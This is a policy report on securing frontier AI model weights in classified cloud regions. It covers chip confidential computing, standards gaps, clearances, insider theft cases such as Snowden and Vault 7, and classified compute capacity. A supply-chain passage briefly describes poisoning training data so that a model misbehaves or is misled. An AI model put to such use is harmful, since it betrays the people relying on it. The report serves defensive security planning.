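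Outside accreditation is one clear advantage of a government region. A government official inspects and accredits a SCIF, whereas the SL5 draft lets the developer's own chief security officer or site manager certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A developer in a classified region would avoid that problem for the building, but might still need to add racks and rearrange rooms.

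The draft also doesn't specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether every rack needs full shielding. It suggests that ICD 705 itself may need an update for AI data centres. An accredited building is therefore a strong starting point for SL5, but nobody can yet say exactly how much work would remain.

### Accelerators and the gaps in confidential computing

A chip still has to decrypt weights to run a model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that methods for computing directly on encrypted data are too slow for models of this size. The decrypted weights therefore need protection inside the machine.

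Confidential computing provides some of this protection. The hardware keeps data in an isolated area, turns off debugging tools that could expose what happens inside, and produces a signed proof of which software is running. A developer can then release its decryption keys only to a machine whose proof shows that it is running the right program.

This alone does not meet the upper security levels. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's 2024 report, confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 requires that the isolated area resist physical attack, that the key encrypting the weights originate and stay inside it, and that the code there be fixed in advance, audited and signed.

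Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to protect itself without relying on the server it sits in. It should hold its own keys, run only signed code, refuse the server access to its memory and encrypt what it sends to other accelerators. It should also resist tampering wherever weights are unencrypted. They find that commercial chips fall short in three ways:

- On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checks depend on the server's main processor.
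- The makers of commercial chips do not claim to protect against physical attacks.
- Current chips cannot ensure that a series of individually permitted operations won't leak data when someone combines them.

Nvidia's own documentation supports the first finding. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that confidential computing on these accelerators requires particular Intel or AMD processors with their own isolation features. The second finding needs a small qualification. The same paper describes encryption intended to guard against physical attacks on the connection between processor and accelerator, provided both chips support it. That covers the connection, but the SL5 draft also calls for protecting the chip's computing cores and memory.

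Moving to a classified building does not change any of this, because the providers buy accelerators from the same few companies as everyone else. The Nvidia H200 accelerators in Microsoft's classified clouds belong to the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell. IL6 does not require better chips either. According to the SL5 draft, CNSSI 1253 requires checks on a machine's start-up process only for components that support them.

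Newer hardware closes part of the gap. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin system, which puts 72 accelerators in one rack, was in full production by late 2026, and that its confidential computing now covers the whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection among its processors and accelerators, which addresses one of the SL5 draft's main requirements. It adds that this kind of protection alone will not stop a determined attacker. A June talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) described the further challenge of proving that dozens of chips and switches form one trustworthy system.

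Weights are harder to protect when a developer runs them on several kinds of chip, because they are only as safe as the least secure one. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter by elsiejang1, notes that Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, and that Google's did not yet support confidential computing when the newsletter came out. A classified region might help by limiting a model to one kind of chip, but a developer could set the same limit outside such a region.

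Chipmakers have to include most of the missing features before they finish a chip's design, so a developer must ask for them years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time for their 2028 or 2029 target. In the meantime, they see two possible workarounds. A 2024 research design removes the main processor from the parts a user has to trust. A developer could also restrict its accelerators to combined programs it has checked for leaks, which would avoid waiting for chipmakers but make its software more complicated.

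### What existing standards miss

The security of model weights also depends on the separate management networks that administrators use to restart servers, monitor them for faults and update their firmware, the software built into the hardware. NIST considers threats to firmware among the most serious in an AI data centre. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, so malicious firmware can bypass many security tools and survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

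NIST's draft finds no established standards specifically for AI data centre security. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has guidance, and identifies differences that the new guidance will need to address. AI data centres contain more accelerators, serve more outside users and exchange more data with other systems. Their accelerators often lack adequate monitoring, and memory that is not cleared properly may still hold one customer's data when the next customer's work begins. Hardware can fail daily or even hourly, which makes it harder to tell an attack from an ordinary fault.

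The Foundation for American Innovation reaches a similar conclusion about common standards, including SP 800-53. It studied data centres that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. Traditional security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving a site, but most traffic in these data centres passes between accelerators, over connections with no suitable place to inspect it. The standards also don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training in case something fails. These copies are portable, so their storage needs the same protection as the finished weights.

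These findings matter for classified regions because IL6 builds on SP 800-53. The government's additions make a region much harder to enter, but they do not necessarily specify how to protect checkpoints or monitor traffic between accelerators.

NIST's draft will not settle the matter soon, because NIST accepted comments until 25 September 2026 and describes the document as groundwork for later guidelines. The draft leaves buildings, staff and the full supply chain to a related project. Under federal law, NIST guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems approve, so even a finished version would not automatically bind the operators of a classified region.

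### Security clearances, legal powers and threat intelligence

A classified region's clearest advantage is the people who work there. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five-tier vetting system as the closest a private company can get to government clearances. Applicants fill in a form modelled on the government's background questionnaire, but the company can check their answers only against sources legally open to private employers. The two highest tiers add interviews with the applicant and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months, depending on the tier.

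The draft's stricter rules inside the building are meant to compensate for this weaker vetting. Only people in the highest tier may enter protected areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Important operations on weights need approval from two people, at least one from that tier. These rules make it harder for one disloyal employee to act alone, but they do less to stop two who cooperate or a spy whom the vetting was supposed to catch.

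Government agencies can vet people for clearances using official records and intelligence that companies can't access. Organizations that handle classified information must also run an insider threat programme that combines security, legal and personnel information. A private company that wants to monitor its employees closely may run into state privacy law, and the SL5 draft raises this concern about California and Illinois.

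Agencies also know more about what foreign spies are doing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organizations, concludes that threats from states exceed what any one company can handle. It recommends that the government share classified threat intelligence with AI developers and help create vetting suited to people who work with sensitive AI systems. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security services and could gain from some of its recommendations, although independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. The experts ranked information sharing second in importance among all the priorities, and confidential computing fourth.

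Renting part of a classified region would give a developer only some of these benefits. The provider's guards and technicians would already have clearances, but the developer's own engineers would still need clearances to work inside, and many might not qualify. Access to threat intelligence would depend on the developer's relationship with the government. The SL5 draft lists classified contracts as one way for a developer to get government help with vetting, so an arrangement to use a classified region might create that kind of relationship.

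Clearances are the hardest part of a classified region for a private company to copy. A developer can buy shielded racks and ask chipmakers for better accelerators, but it cannot give itself the right to search government records when vetting staff. If insiders are the main danger, this is a strong reason to use a classified region.

### Supply chain

State attackers may also tamper with equipment before it arrives. The SL5 draft follows a separate NIST guide on supply chains, SP 800-161. The draft asks developers to keep a list of their suppliers, check them continuously and pass the same requirements down to subcontractors. It also asks them to inspect important parts for tampering and counterfeits, and to test a sample of accelerators to confirm that their security features work.

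The government also has some advantages here. Its Trusted Foundry programme vets manufacturers of sensitive chips, and private companies can use it only when working on government contracts. Thiergart and colleagues think the programme could be useful for some components. It would help much less with accelerators if the only companies that can make competitive ones were outside it. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that AI hardware comes from relatively few vendors, which gives buyers little leverage over security.

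The SL5 draft treats training data as part of the supply chain. Someone could plant material that makes a model misbehave after training on it, or that misleads the model while it is working. The draft requires developers to quarantine all incoming data until it passes automated checks, and to have people review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues admit that current detection methods cannot reliably stop a skilled attacker. Classified regions have rules about moving files between networks, but government secrecy rules deal mainly with leaks and ordinary malware, and were not written to address text that could mislead an AI model.

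### Protection from the cloud operator's own staff

A developer that uses someone else's data centre also has to consider the people who run it. NIST describes a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared AI data centres. Users want to protect their data, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators want to protect their equipment from both. In a classified region, the government would be both a major user and the authority that approves the site.

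Cloud companies can limit what their own staff can do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that AWS promises in its service terms for the Nitro System to keep operators out of customers' running machines, and that an outside company has reviewed the design. The review matters because customers can't easily check the claim themselves.

Staff who cannot read the contents of a running machine may still control the systems that manage it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that these systems can shut machines down, copy them or change their security settings, so a provider needs to restrict access to them too. Their analysis covers only running a finished model, and an unprotected backup elsewhere could still expose the weights.

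Physical access is harder to deal with because the operator's technicians have to repair servers and replace parts, and current accelerators do not fully protect weights from someone who can handle the hardware. In a classified region, the main defences are the technician's clearance and the presence of other cleared people. The forum argument about Amazon's insiders centred on this problem.

A developer that built its own SL5 site would choose and supervise its own technicians, but it could rely only on private vetting. In a classified region, the provider's staff are better vetted but answer to another company. Neither arrangement is clearly safer for every developer. The strongest arrangement would combine government-cleared technicians with chips that protect the weights even from those technicians, but such chips do not yet meet the SL5 draft's requirements.

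### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's August 2026 proposal for secure inference data centres avoids some of these problems because the facilities would only run finished models, which is much less than a cloud region does. The proposal divides each facility into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, hardware devices that let data travel in only one direction. It also uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification, for the most important components and for the rules by which the parts communicate. It leaves out every feature the facility doesn't need, so there is less to check and attack.

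RAND's view that proven technology is enough for such a facility seems to conflict with the SL5 draft, which finds that current accelerators fall short. The difference may come from what each facility has to do. In RAND's design, the software rarely changes, few people can reach the hardware and outside connections are very limited, so the accelerators are less exposed and their weaknesses may matter less. A general-purpose region has many customers, changing software and regular maintenance, so it depends more on the chips to keep weights safe.

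Because of these same restrictions, RAND recommends the facilities only for specialized uses, and research that needs frequent software changes would be ruled out. The design is still a proposal. RAND asks interested organizations to begin detailed design and prototyping, so no operating facility exists yet to test against real attackers.

A related design exercise gives a sense of what a developer might have to give up. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026) looked for a way to secure an AI data centre against a state. They began with the losses the data centre had to prevent, then removed unnecessary steps and features before choosing controls. They settled on fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and very few people on site, and users would have to accept delays and interruptions.

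Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose design has "limited upside". Their slides include no measurements to support this, and security experts might weigh the trade-offs differently. But the conclusion is a direct argument against reusing a classified region, which is a general-purpose cloud with many added controls.

A provider could partly answer the objection by setting aside a hall inside a classified region. The hall would serve one developer, run fixed software on dedicated accelerators and send data out through a single capped link. It would keep the region's guards, cleared technicians and accredited walls. The developer and provider would still have to design most of what goes inside, and a government official would have to approve it.

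## The record of theft and compromise in government-accredited systems

People have stolen very large amounts of secret material from accredited US government networks. In the best-documented cases, the thieves were employees or contractors who already had permission to use the network. Foreign hackers have mostly breached unclassified systems, which are easier to reach from the internet. People who cite past breaches in arguments about model weights don't always make this distinction, but it changes what a breach implies about a classified region.

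### Insiders on classified networks

Edward Snowden administered computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii as a contractor. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he removed about 1.5 million documents from the NSA's internal classified network and from JWICS, which carries Top Secret intelligence between agencies. His mass downloads began on 12 July 2012, almost eleven months before the first newspaper article based on them appeared on 5 June 2013. His employer reported him to the NSA's security office the day the article appeared.

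Snowden did not need advanced skills. He used two common downloading programs that administrators already had on the network, searched colleagues' personal drives and got several colleagues to give him their login details. The volume he copied set off no alerts because moving large numbers of files was part of his job. When a fellow administrator asked why Snowden's personal drive was so full, he gave an explanation that fitted his duties. The committee is openly hostile to Snowden and did not interview him, though its account of his methods relies heavily on NSA records.

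Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer, stole an archive of the agency's hacking tools, later called Vault 7. The agency had revoked his administrator rights after he used them to regain access to a project he no longer worked on. According to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*, on 20 April 2016, after his colleagues had left the office, he restored his rights through an administrator session he had secretly left open, broke into the backups and copied the archive. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the material to WikiLeaks, which began publishing it on 7 March 2017.

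The network Schulte stole from was certified and accredited, and it met every CIA requirement in force at the time. But the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls its everyday security "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable drives, and nobody monitored what users did. The CIA learned of the theft only from WikiLeaks, nearly a year after it happened. The task force could not determine how much Schulte had taken, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

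Jack Teixeira's job as a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard gave him access to JWICS, one of the networks that Snowden had copied from a decade earlier. He posted Secret and Top Secret material on the chat platform Discord from early 2022 until shortly before his arrest in April 2023. The Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* says he posted images of hundreds of classified documents.

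Teixeira's methods were even simpler than Snowden's. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) reports that he first typed out passages, then began taking documents home to photograph. On some night shifts only three people were in the secure facility, and their printing was unmonitored. Between the summer of 2022 and January 2023, colleagues noticed him four times looking at intelligence he had no need to see, and his superiors told him more than once to stop. Three people who had a duty to report the details to security officials chose not to.

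These cases weaken what is otherwise the best argument for a classified region, which is that its staff are cleared. All three men had passed government vetting and did technical work of the kind that keeps a cloud region running. The vetting had gaps. When a contractor reinvestigated Snowden in 2011, it did not verify his earlier job at the CIA or speak to his supervisors there. Investigators found some negative information about Teixeira, but his unit never received it.

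The three also acted without a foreign state's money or expertise. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees, among other attackers, and it is two levels below the security a developer would want against top-priority state operations. If one technician acting alone could take large amounts of data from an accredited network, a state that recruited a similar technician presumably could have too.

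Defences may have improved since. The CIA's task force noted that the agency's main office network already had the monitoring that Schulte's network lacked, and recommended extra protection for hacking tools. But agencies have been slow to fix known problems. The House Intelligence Committee found in 2016, three years after Snowden's disclosures, that the NSA had not yet made its planned improvements. Teixeira's leak began a little over five years later.

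### Foreign hackers and mostly unclassified systems

In one of the best-known thefts by a state, disclosed in 2015, hackers stole US personnel records. ProPublica reports that the attack, which investigators linked to Chinese state hackers, first targeted a government contractor. It compromised personal information on more than 22 million people, most of whom had applied for security clearances. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the cloud mailboxes of senior US officials and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

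Two more cases came to light in November 2026. The CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies found a breach that exposed some of their unclassified information, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The hackers had reached a system for open-source intelligence, which analysts compile from public material. The breach did not affect classified systems, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in DiMolfetta's *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (2026). Days later, news emerged that hackers had also entered the Air Force's cloud computing system. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026) reports that they did not reach any classified or mission-critical systems.

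If later investigation supports those early accounts, both cases are mildly encouraging for supporters of classified regions. The attackers got into networks belonging to some of the most security-conscious parts of the government, but the separation between unclassified and classified systems seems to have worked.

A breach of an unclassified system can make classified systems less safe. Stolen files on millions of clearance applicants could help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to try to recruit, and the insider cases show how much one recruit might take.

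Malware from a foreign state has also reached classified networks. In 2008 an infected flash drive carried malicious code onto US military computers, and the code spread through unclassified and classified networks. The protection an air gap gives therefore depends on the rules for carrying files across it. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed the infection in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 and attributed the code to a foreign intelligence agency. He wrote that the code created a foothold from which data could have been sent to foreign servers, but did not say that any had been.

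### Microsoft's engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. To get around this, Microsoft used "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances who entered commands for the foreign engineers.

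When a cloud product needed repair, an engineer in China took on the job, met an escort on a video call and sent commands, which the escort copied into the government's system. Many escorts could not tell whether a command was harmful. One contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. That contractor had advertised escort jobs starting at $18 an hour, with a Secret clearance as the main requirement and technical skills only preferred.

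ProPublica's reporting covered systems at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are unclassified, but not Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds. ProPublica found no evidence of theft, but said it was difficult to know whether an escorted engineer had ever attacked the government.

Microsoft said that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an internal review checked requests for safety. It also said it had described the arrangement to the government during authorization. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the Defense Department, and the plan did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers. Microsoft declined to comment on the omission. By then it had stopped using engineers in China for the department's cloud systems.

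Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by announcing a letter of concern to Microsoft over a "breach of trust", an outside audit of the escort programme and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code. In September 2025 the Pentagon banned cloud vendors from using staff in China on its systems and told them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers. Hegseth had written that foreign engineers should never have access, but the department later said that escorted access might be an acceptable risk, depending partly on the engineer's country.

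The arrangement lasted a long time under government supervision, which is worrying for a developer considering a classified region. An outside auditor, FedRAMP and DISA were all supposed to review Microsoft's documents. Yet when ProPublica asked DISA about digital escorts, its spokesperson replied, "Literally no one seems to know anything about this". DISA also issues the IL6 authorizations that Secret cloud regions depend on. Those regions have stricter staffing rules, but the officials who approve them must still check that providers follow the rules. In this case, they missed a practice that involved hundreds of support sessions a month.

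### Commercial classified regions

AWS has run a Top Secret region since 2014, and there seems to be no publicly known compromise of a commercial classified region. A web search for breaches of AWS's classified regions found none, and neither did a news search for breaches of classified networks. The searches did not cover Microsoft's or Google's regions by name, so they are weaker evidence about AWS's competitors.

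Twelve years without a known breach is weak evidence of security, because the government could keep a breach secret by classifying it, and a careful intruder might still be inside undetected.

In September 2017 researchers at the security company UpGuard found Army intelligence files on an Amazon storage site that anyone on the internet could reach. AWSInsider (2017) reports that three of the files were downloadable, and that one held a virtual hard drive containing files marked Top Secret. The material leaked because a copy had been wrongly placed on Amazon's ordinary commercial cloud, so the incident has no bearing on the defences of the Top Secret region.

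### Hidden thefts and the IAPS judgement

Public cases are a poor sample of what spies have stolen. The public learned of Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira because the material they took ended up online or in newspapers. A foreign intelligence service would keep such a theft secret. The CIA task force wrote that if Schulte had stolen the agency's tools for a foreign state and nobody had published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, the specialized networks that its operational units ran for themselves.

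Secrecy also hides the defenders' successes. Nobody outside government knows how many attacks on classified networks have failed, or how many of those networks have never lost anything important. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot work out how often accredited systems fail, or compare that rate with the rate for the commercial data centres where most weights are now.

This makes it hard to assess the most direct published judgement, which comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that interviewed or took advice from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* concludes that "even high-security government systems are frequently breached by foreign actors", but its executive summary gives no examples. Public evidence clearly supports the claim if "high-security" includes the email and personnel systems of important agencies.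 If the term means isolated Top Secret networks, the public cases do not justify "frequently". The 2008 malware is one confirmed example of a foreign service getting into such a network, and the insider thefts show that recruiting an insider would work. The experts may know of other cases that they cannot discuss.

So the sceptics are right that accreditation alone should not reassure a developer. But a developer has to keep its weights somewhere, and it is much less clear that classified networks do worse than the alternatives.

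### Stealing documents and stealing weights

Nearly all of these thefts involved documents, emails or personal records, which are easier to steal than weights. Teixeira could copy intelligence by typing it out, but nobody could type out terabytes of weights, which is partly why IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible". Documents are also useful one at a time, so a thief who is caught halfway has already done damage, while half of a model's weights would probably be worth far less than half the value of the full set.

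Fewer people also need access to model weights than to intelligence reports. Reports are written to be read, and JWICS gives many analysts and technicians access to them, but a developer can keep nearly all its staff away from the weights themselves.

The Vault 7 theft offers some evidence that large volumes of data are harder to steal. The CIA task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the finished versions of the tools. One reason it gave was that the folder, at several terabytes, was harder to export. But the folder was also better protected than the rest, so its size may not have been the main obstacle.

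The same case shows that a model's large size might do little to prevent theft on a badly run network. The task force's upper estimate of 34 terabytes is 17 times the size of a 2-terabyte model, and even the lower estimate of 180 gigabytes would be enough for a smaller one. The NSA's monitoring did not distinguish Snowden's bulk copying from normal work, and theft could be just as hard to detect at a developer, where engineers move very large files all day. Weights are harder to steal than documents only if there is a physical limit on how fast they can leave and someone controls the drives that people carry out, and Schulte's network was accredited without effective drive controls.

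## How much AI computing the classified regions can supply

Cloud companies don't publish how many accelerators their classified regions hold, but in 2026 the agencies that use those regions were short of the newest ones. The regions can already run models close to the frontier for government users, so they could probably run one for a small research group. Training a frontier model there would take a much larger cluster. Plans that might supply one require new buildings, and some also need money that Congress has not approved.

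### The chip shortage at the intelligence agencies

In May 2026 The New York Times, citing current and former US officials, reported that a shortage of advanced chips had kept the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. The officials said the newest OpenAI models required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which combines a general-purpose processor with Blackwell accelerators. The article also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*.

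Besides buying Grace Blackwell chips, the agencies would have needed buildings that could provide the large amount of electricity and the liquid cooling the chips require. They had not set aside enough money for such buildings in earlier years. Even with immediate funding, they would have had to wait a significant time for AWS and other providers to build suitable data centres, because companies cannot quickly convert a commercial data centre to classified use.

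The agencies still had some capable models. Anthropic's Mythos ran more efficiently on the new chips but also worked on the previous generation. The White House let the NSA keep using it despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Microsoft's classified clouds had GPT-5.2, but in September the newer GPT-5.6 models had still reached only its unclassified government cloud. The delay is consistent with a continuing shortage, but slow approvals could also explain it.

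The White House would not discuss the shortage and dismissed the reporting as "selectively sourced, unverified claims". But Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly described a similar problem. He called computing capacity a bottleneck in a May talk covered in DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*, and said the department was looking for more capacity at every classification level.

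Stanley also gave a rare figure for military use, saying that agentic workflows, in which AI systems carry out multi-step tasks, used 894 million tokens a day during the war with Iran. That averages about 10,000 tokens a second and would cost under $4,500 a day at the running cost RAND cited in 2024, which was less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Newer models may cost more to run, the figure may leave out other uses, and armed forces need spare capacity for emergencies. Still, the volume is small enough to suggest that the main problem is getting suitable chips into accredited buildings.

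The Pentagon's existing chips are also scattered. In April, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) described the department's accelerators as "fragmented, disconnected" clusters bought as needs arose. Scattered clusters can run models that answer questions from users in different places, but they are poorly suited to training a large model, which requires thousands of accelerators to exchange data constantly.

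Four days after the Times article, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to congressional leaders that the government had underinvested in computing for frontier AI (Lehane, 2026). Lehane asked for "strategic compute", a ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and technicians, and compared it to the national petroleum reserve. The letter's main example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model because the laboratory already had the machine.

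OpenAI has a commercial interest in this, since it sells the models that would run on the new chips, and the agencies reportedly could not use its models. The officials' accounts are better evidence that the shortage exists than Lehane's, but neither includes an estimate of its size.

### Money that Congress has not approved

The White House responded to the shortage with a secret request for $9 billion, partly for infrastructure that can support Grace Blackwell. It also redirected $800 million to get computing capacity sooner. Congress has to approve the $9 billion, and public records don't show whether it has approved any.

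The intelligence budget is mostly secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives the total request for the national intelligence programme, $81.9 billion, but puts the details in a classified annex. The bill has eleven sections on AI, but none of the public summaries mentions buying computing capacity. In July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said its bill would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models. Both are authorization bills, which set policy and spending limits. Agencies usually can't spend the money until Congress passes a separate appropriations law.

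The Pentagon asked for much more, including $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". That sum seems to include a $29.5 billion plan called the AI Arsenal. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the plan would pay for government-owned data centres at several sites, all accredited as SCIFs, and a first fleet of accelerators for them.

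The $46 billion was part of a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned in June that without the package the department would "not be able to buy as much or move as fast", MeriTalk reported.

By November the package had little chance of passing. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee also thought Congress had run out of time.

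Senate appropriators saved part of the package by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the regular defence bill. The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* assigns $9.4 billion of this to the Golden Dome missile defence programme and $5.7 billion to F-35 fighters. It also describes moving large munitions contracts into the regular budget. The priorities at the top of the summary don't include AI computing, so the bill probably doesn't include the full $46 billion request.

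Even the regular budget was unsettled. In mid-November the Pentagon was operating under a continuing resolution (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). Such a stopgap law normally keeps spending near the previous year's level and prevents new programmes from starting. The House's defence spending bill would also require scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases (Picon, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, 2026). A developer that hoped to rent space in new government-funded facilities would be relying on a budget that could take months to settle and might not fund those facilities.

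### What cloud companies plan to build

Amazon has the largest plan. In 2025 it announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. It expects to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, using Nvidia accelerators and its own Trainium chips. The capacity will be split among Amazon's Top Secret, Secret and unclassified GovCloud regions, but the company has not said how much each will get.

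In August 2026 Amazon announced a plan with Nvidia that is more specific about classification. The companies intend to provide 100,000 Nvidia accelerators for federal work at IL6 (Secret) and above. They gave no site or completion date and did not say whether the accelerators count towards the 1.3 gigawatts.

The 100,000 accelerators for classified work equal only 5% of the 2 million Nvidia accelerators promised in the same announcement for AWS's worldwide data centres in 2027 and 2028. Those 2 million are on top of more than 1 million that AWS had already planned to add from 2026.

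CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents accelerators to leading AI developers, wants to enter the same market. In July it announced that it would work with the defence contractor Leidos to run its AI cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) reports that the two companies had not yet signed definitive agreements. The companies also said deployment would follow federal spending priorities, so the stalled budget could delay this plan too.

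The Next Web argues that clearance, not chips, limits CoreWeave's plan. This and the intelligence officials' seemingly opposite claim can both be true, because CoreWeave has plenty of accelerators in commercial data centres, where agencies can't use them for classified work.

Guerra (2026) wrote in *Oracle Expands AI Infrastructure Options for U.S. Government Customers* that Oracle would offer Nvidia's B300 accelerators in its government regions, but gave no quantity, date or classification level. The public descriptions of Microsoft's and Google's classified services don't give the number of accelerators either.

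| Capacity | Classification | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's H200 accelerators, number unknown | Secret and Top Secret | Running |
| Google's air-gapped servers with accelerators, number unknown | Secret (IL6) | Approved for use |
| Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts | Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret, split unknown | Construction due to begin in 2026 |
| AWS and Nvidia's 100,000 accelerators | Secret and above | Announced, no date |
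| CoreWeave and Leidos's secure sites | Classified, in SCIFs | Announced, final agreements unsigned in July |
| Oracle's B300 accelerators, number unknown | Not specified | Announced, no date |
| The Pentagon's $29.5 billion AI Arsenal | Classified, in SCIFs | Awaiting money from Congress |

Amazon's plan for 1.3 gigawatts is the most likely of these plans to be under construction, because the company set a starting year and is investing its own money. Little of that capacity is probably running yet.

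### How many accelerators 1.3 gigawatts could power

The number of accelerators that 1.3 gigawatts can power depends on how much electricity each one needs, including its share of the processors, network equipment and cooling. A reasonable assumption for a Blackwell accelerator is 2 kilowatts, which gives about 650,000 accelerators. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the number rises to about 870,000. At 3 kilowatts, which may be closer to what newer, more powerful chips need, it falls to about 430,000.

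Only part of the 1.3 gigawatts would be in classified regions. If Amazon gave them half, they could run about 325,000 accelerators at 2 kilowatts each, and a tenth would be enough for 65,000. The 100,000 accelerators in the AWS and Nvidia plan would need about 200 megawatts, or roughly 15% of the total.

A developer would also need enough accelerators in one place, because the SL5 draft standard requires every weight enclave to fit inside a single facility. Amazon has six US government regions: two Top Secret, two Secret and two in GovCloud. An even split would give each region about 108,000 accelerators. Dividing each region's share evenly among three groups of data centres would leave only about 36,000 per group. Amazon may instead concentrate its new capacity in a few large sites, which would make the regions much more useful for training.

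At Amazon's ratio of cost to power, the $9 billion the spy agencies requested would pay for about 117,000 accelerators and the buildings to house them, and the redirected $800 million would pay for about 10,000.

### Training one model

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of the company's training runs had typically been too high. Outsiders may therefore also have overestimated how large a secure training site needs to be.

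The time a run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number the whole cluster completes each second. NVIDIA says two planned Energy Department systems with a combined 110,000 Blackwell accelerators will deliver 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance", or 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second. That is 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second per accelerator, which is a starting point for estimating the speed of each chip.

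Real training runs much slower than the advertised speed. Advertised figures usually describe the fastest and least precise arithmetic a chip can do, while training often needs more precision. Accelerators also spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A more realistic assumption is 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per accelerator, one-twentieth of the advertised speed.

At that rate, 50,000 accelerators complete 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. The table also includes a run five times as large because Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the 2026 models.

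| Accelerators | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 116 days | 579 days |
| 50,000 | 23 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 58 days |

A secure training run therefore needs far less than the full 1.3 gigawatts. At 2 kilowatts each, 50,000 accelerators use 100 megawatts, and a developer willing to wait four months could manage with 10,000 accelerators and 20 megawatts. These are best cases, because they assume all the accelerators work together on one fast network and that the developer repeats none of the run.

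If the older H200 chip did 40% as much useful work as the assumed Blackwell, 10,000 H200s would need about 290 days for 10²⁶ operations, which is too slow for a developer that releases several models a year. It is also unclear whether any classified region has 10,000 accelerators of any kind on a single network.

### Experiments, internal use and customers

Most of a developer's demand for computing comes from work other than final training runs. In a year, 100,000 accelerators could complete about 31 runs of 10²⁶ operations. Amazon is adding millions of accelerators because its customers want to use them for many things besides such runs.

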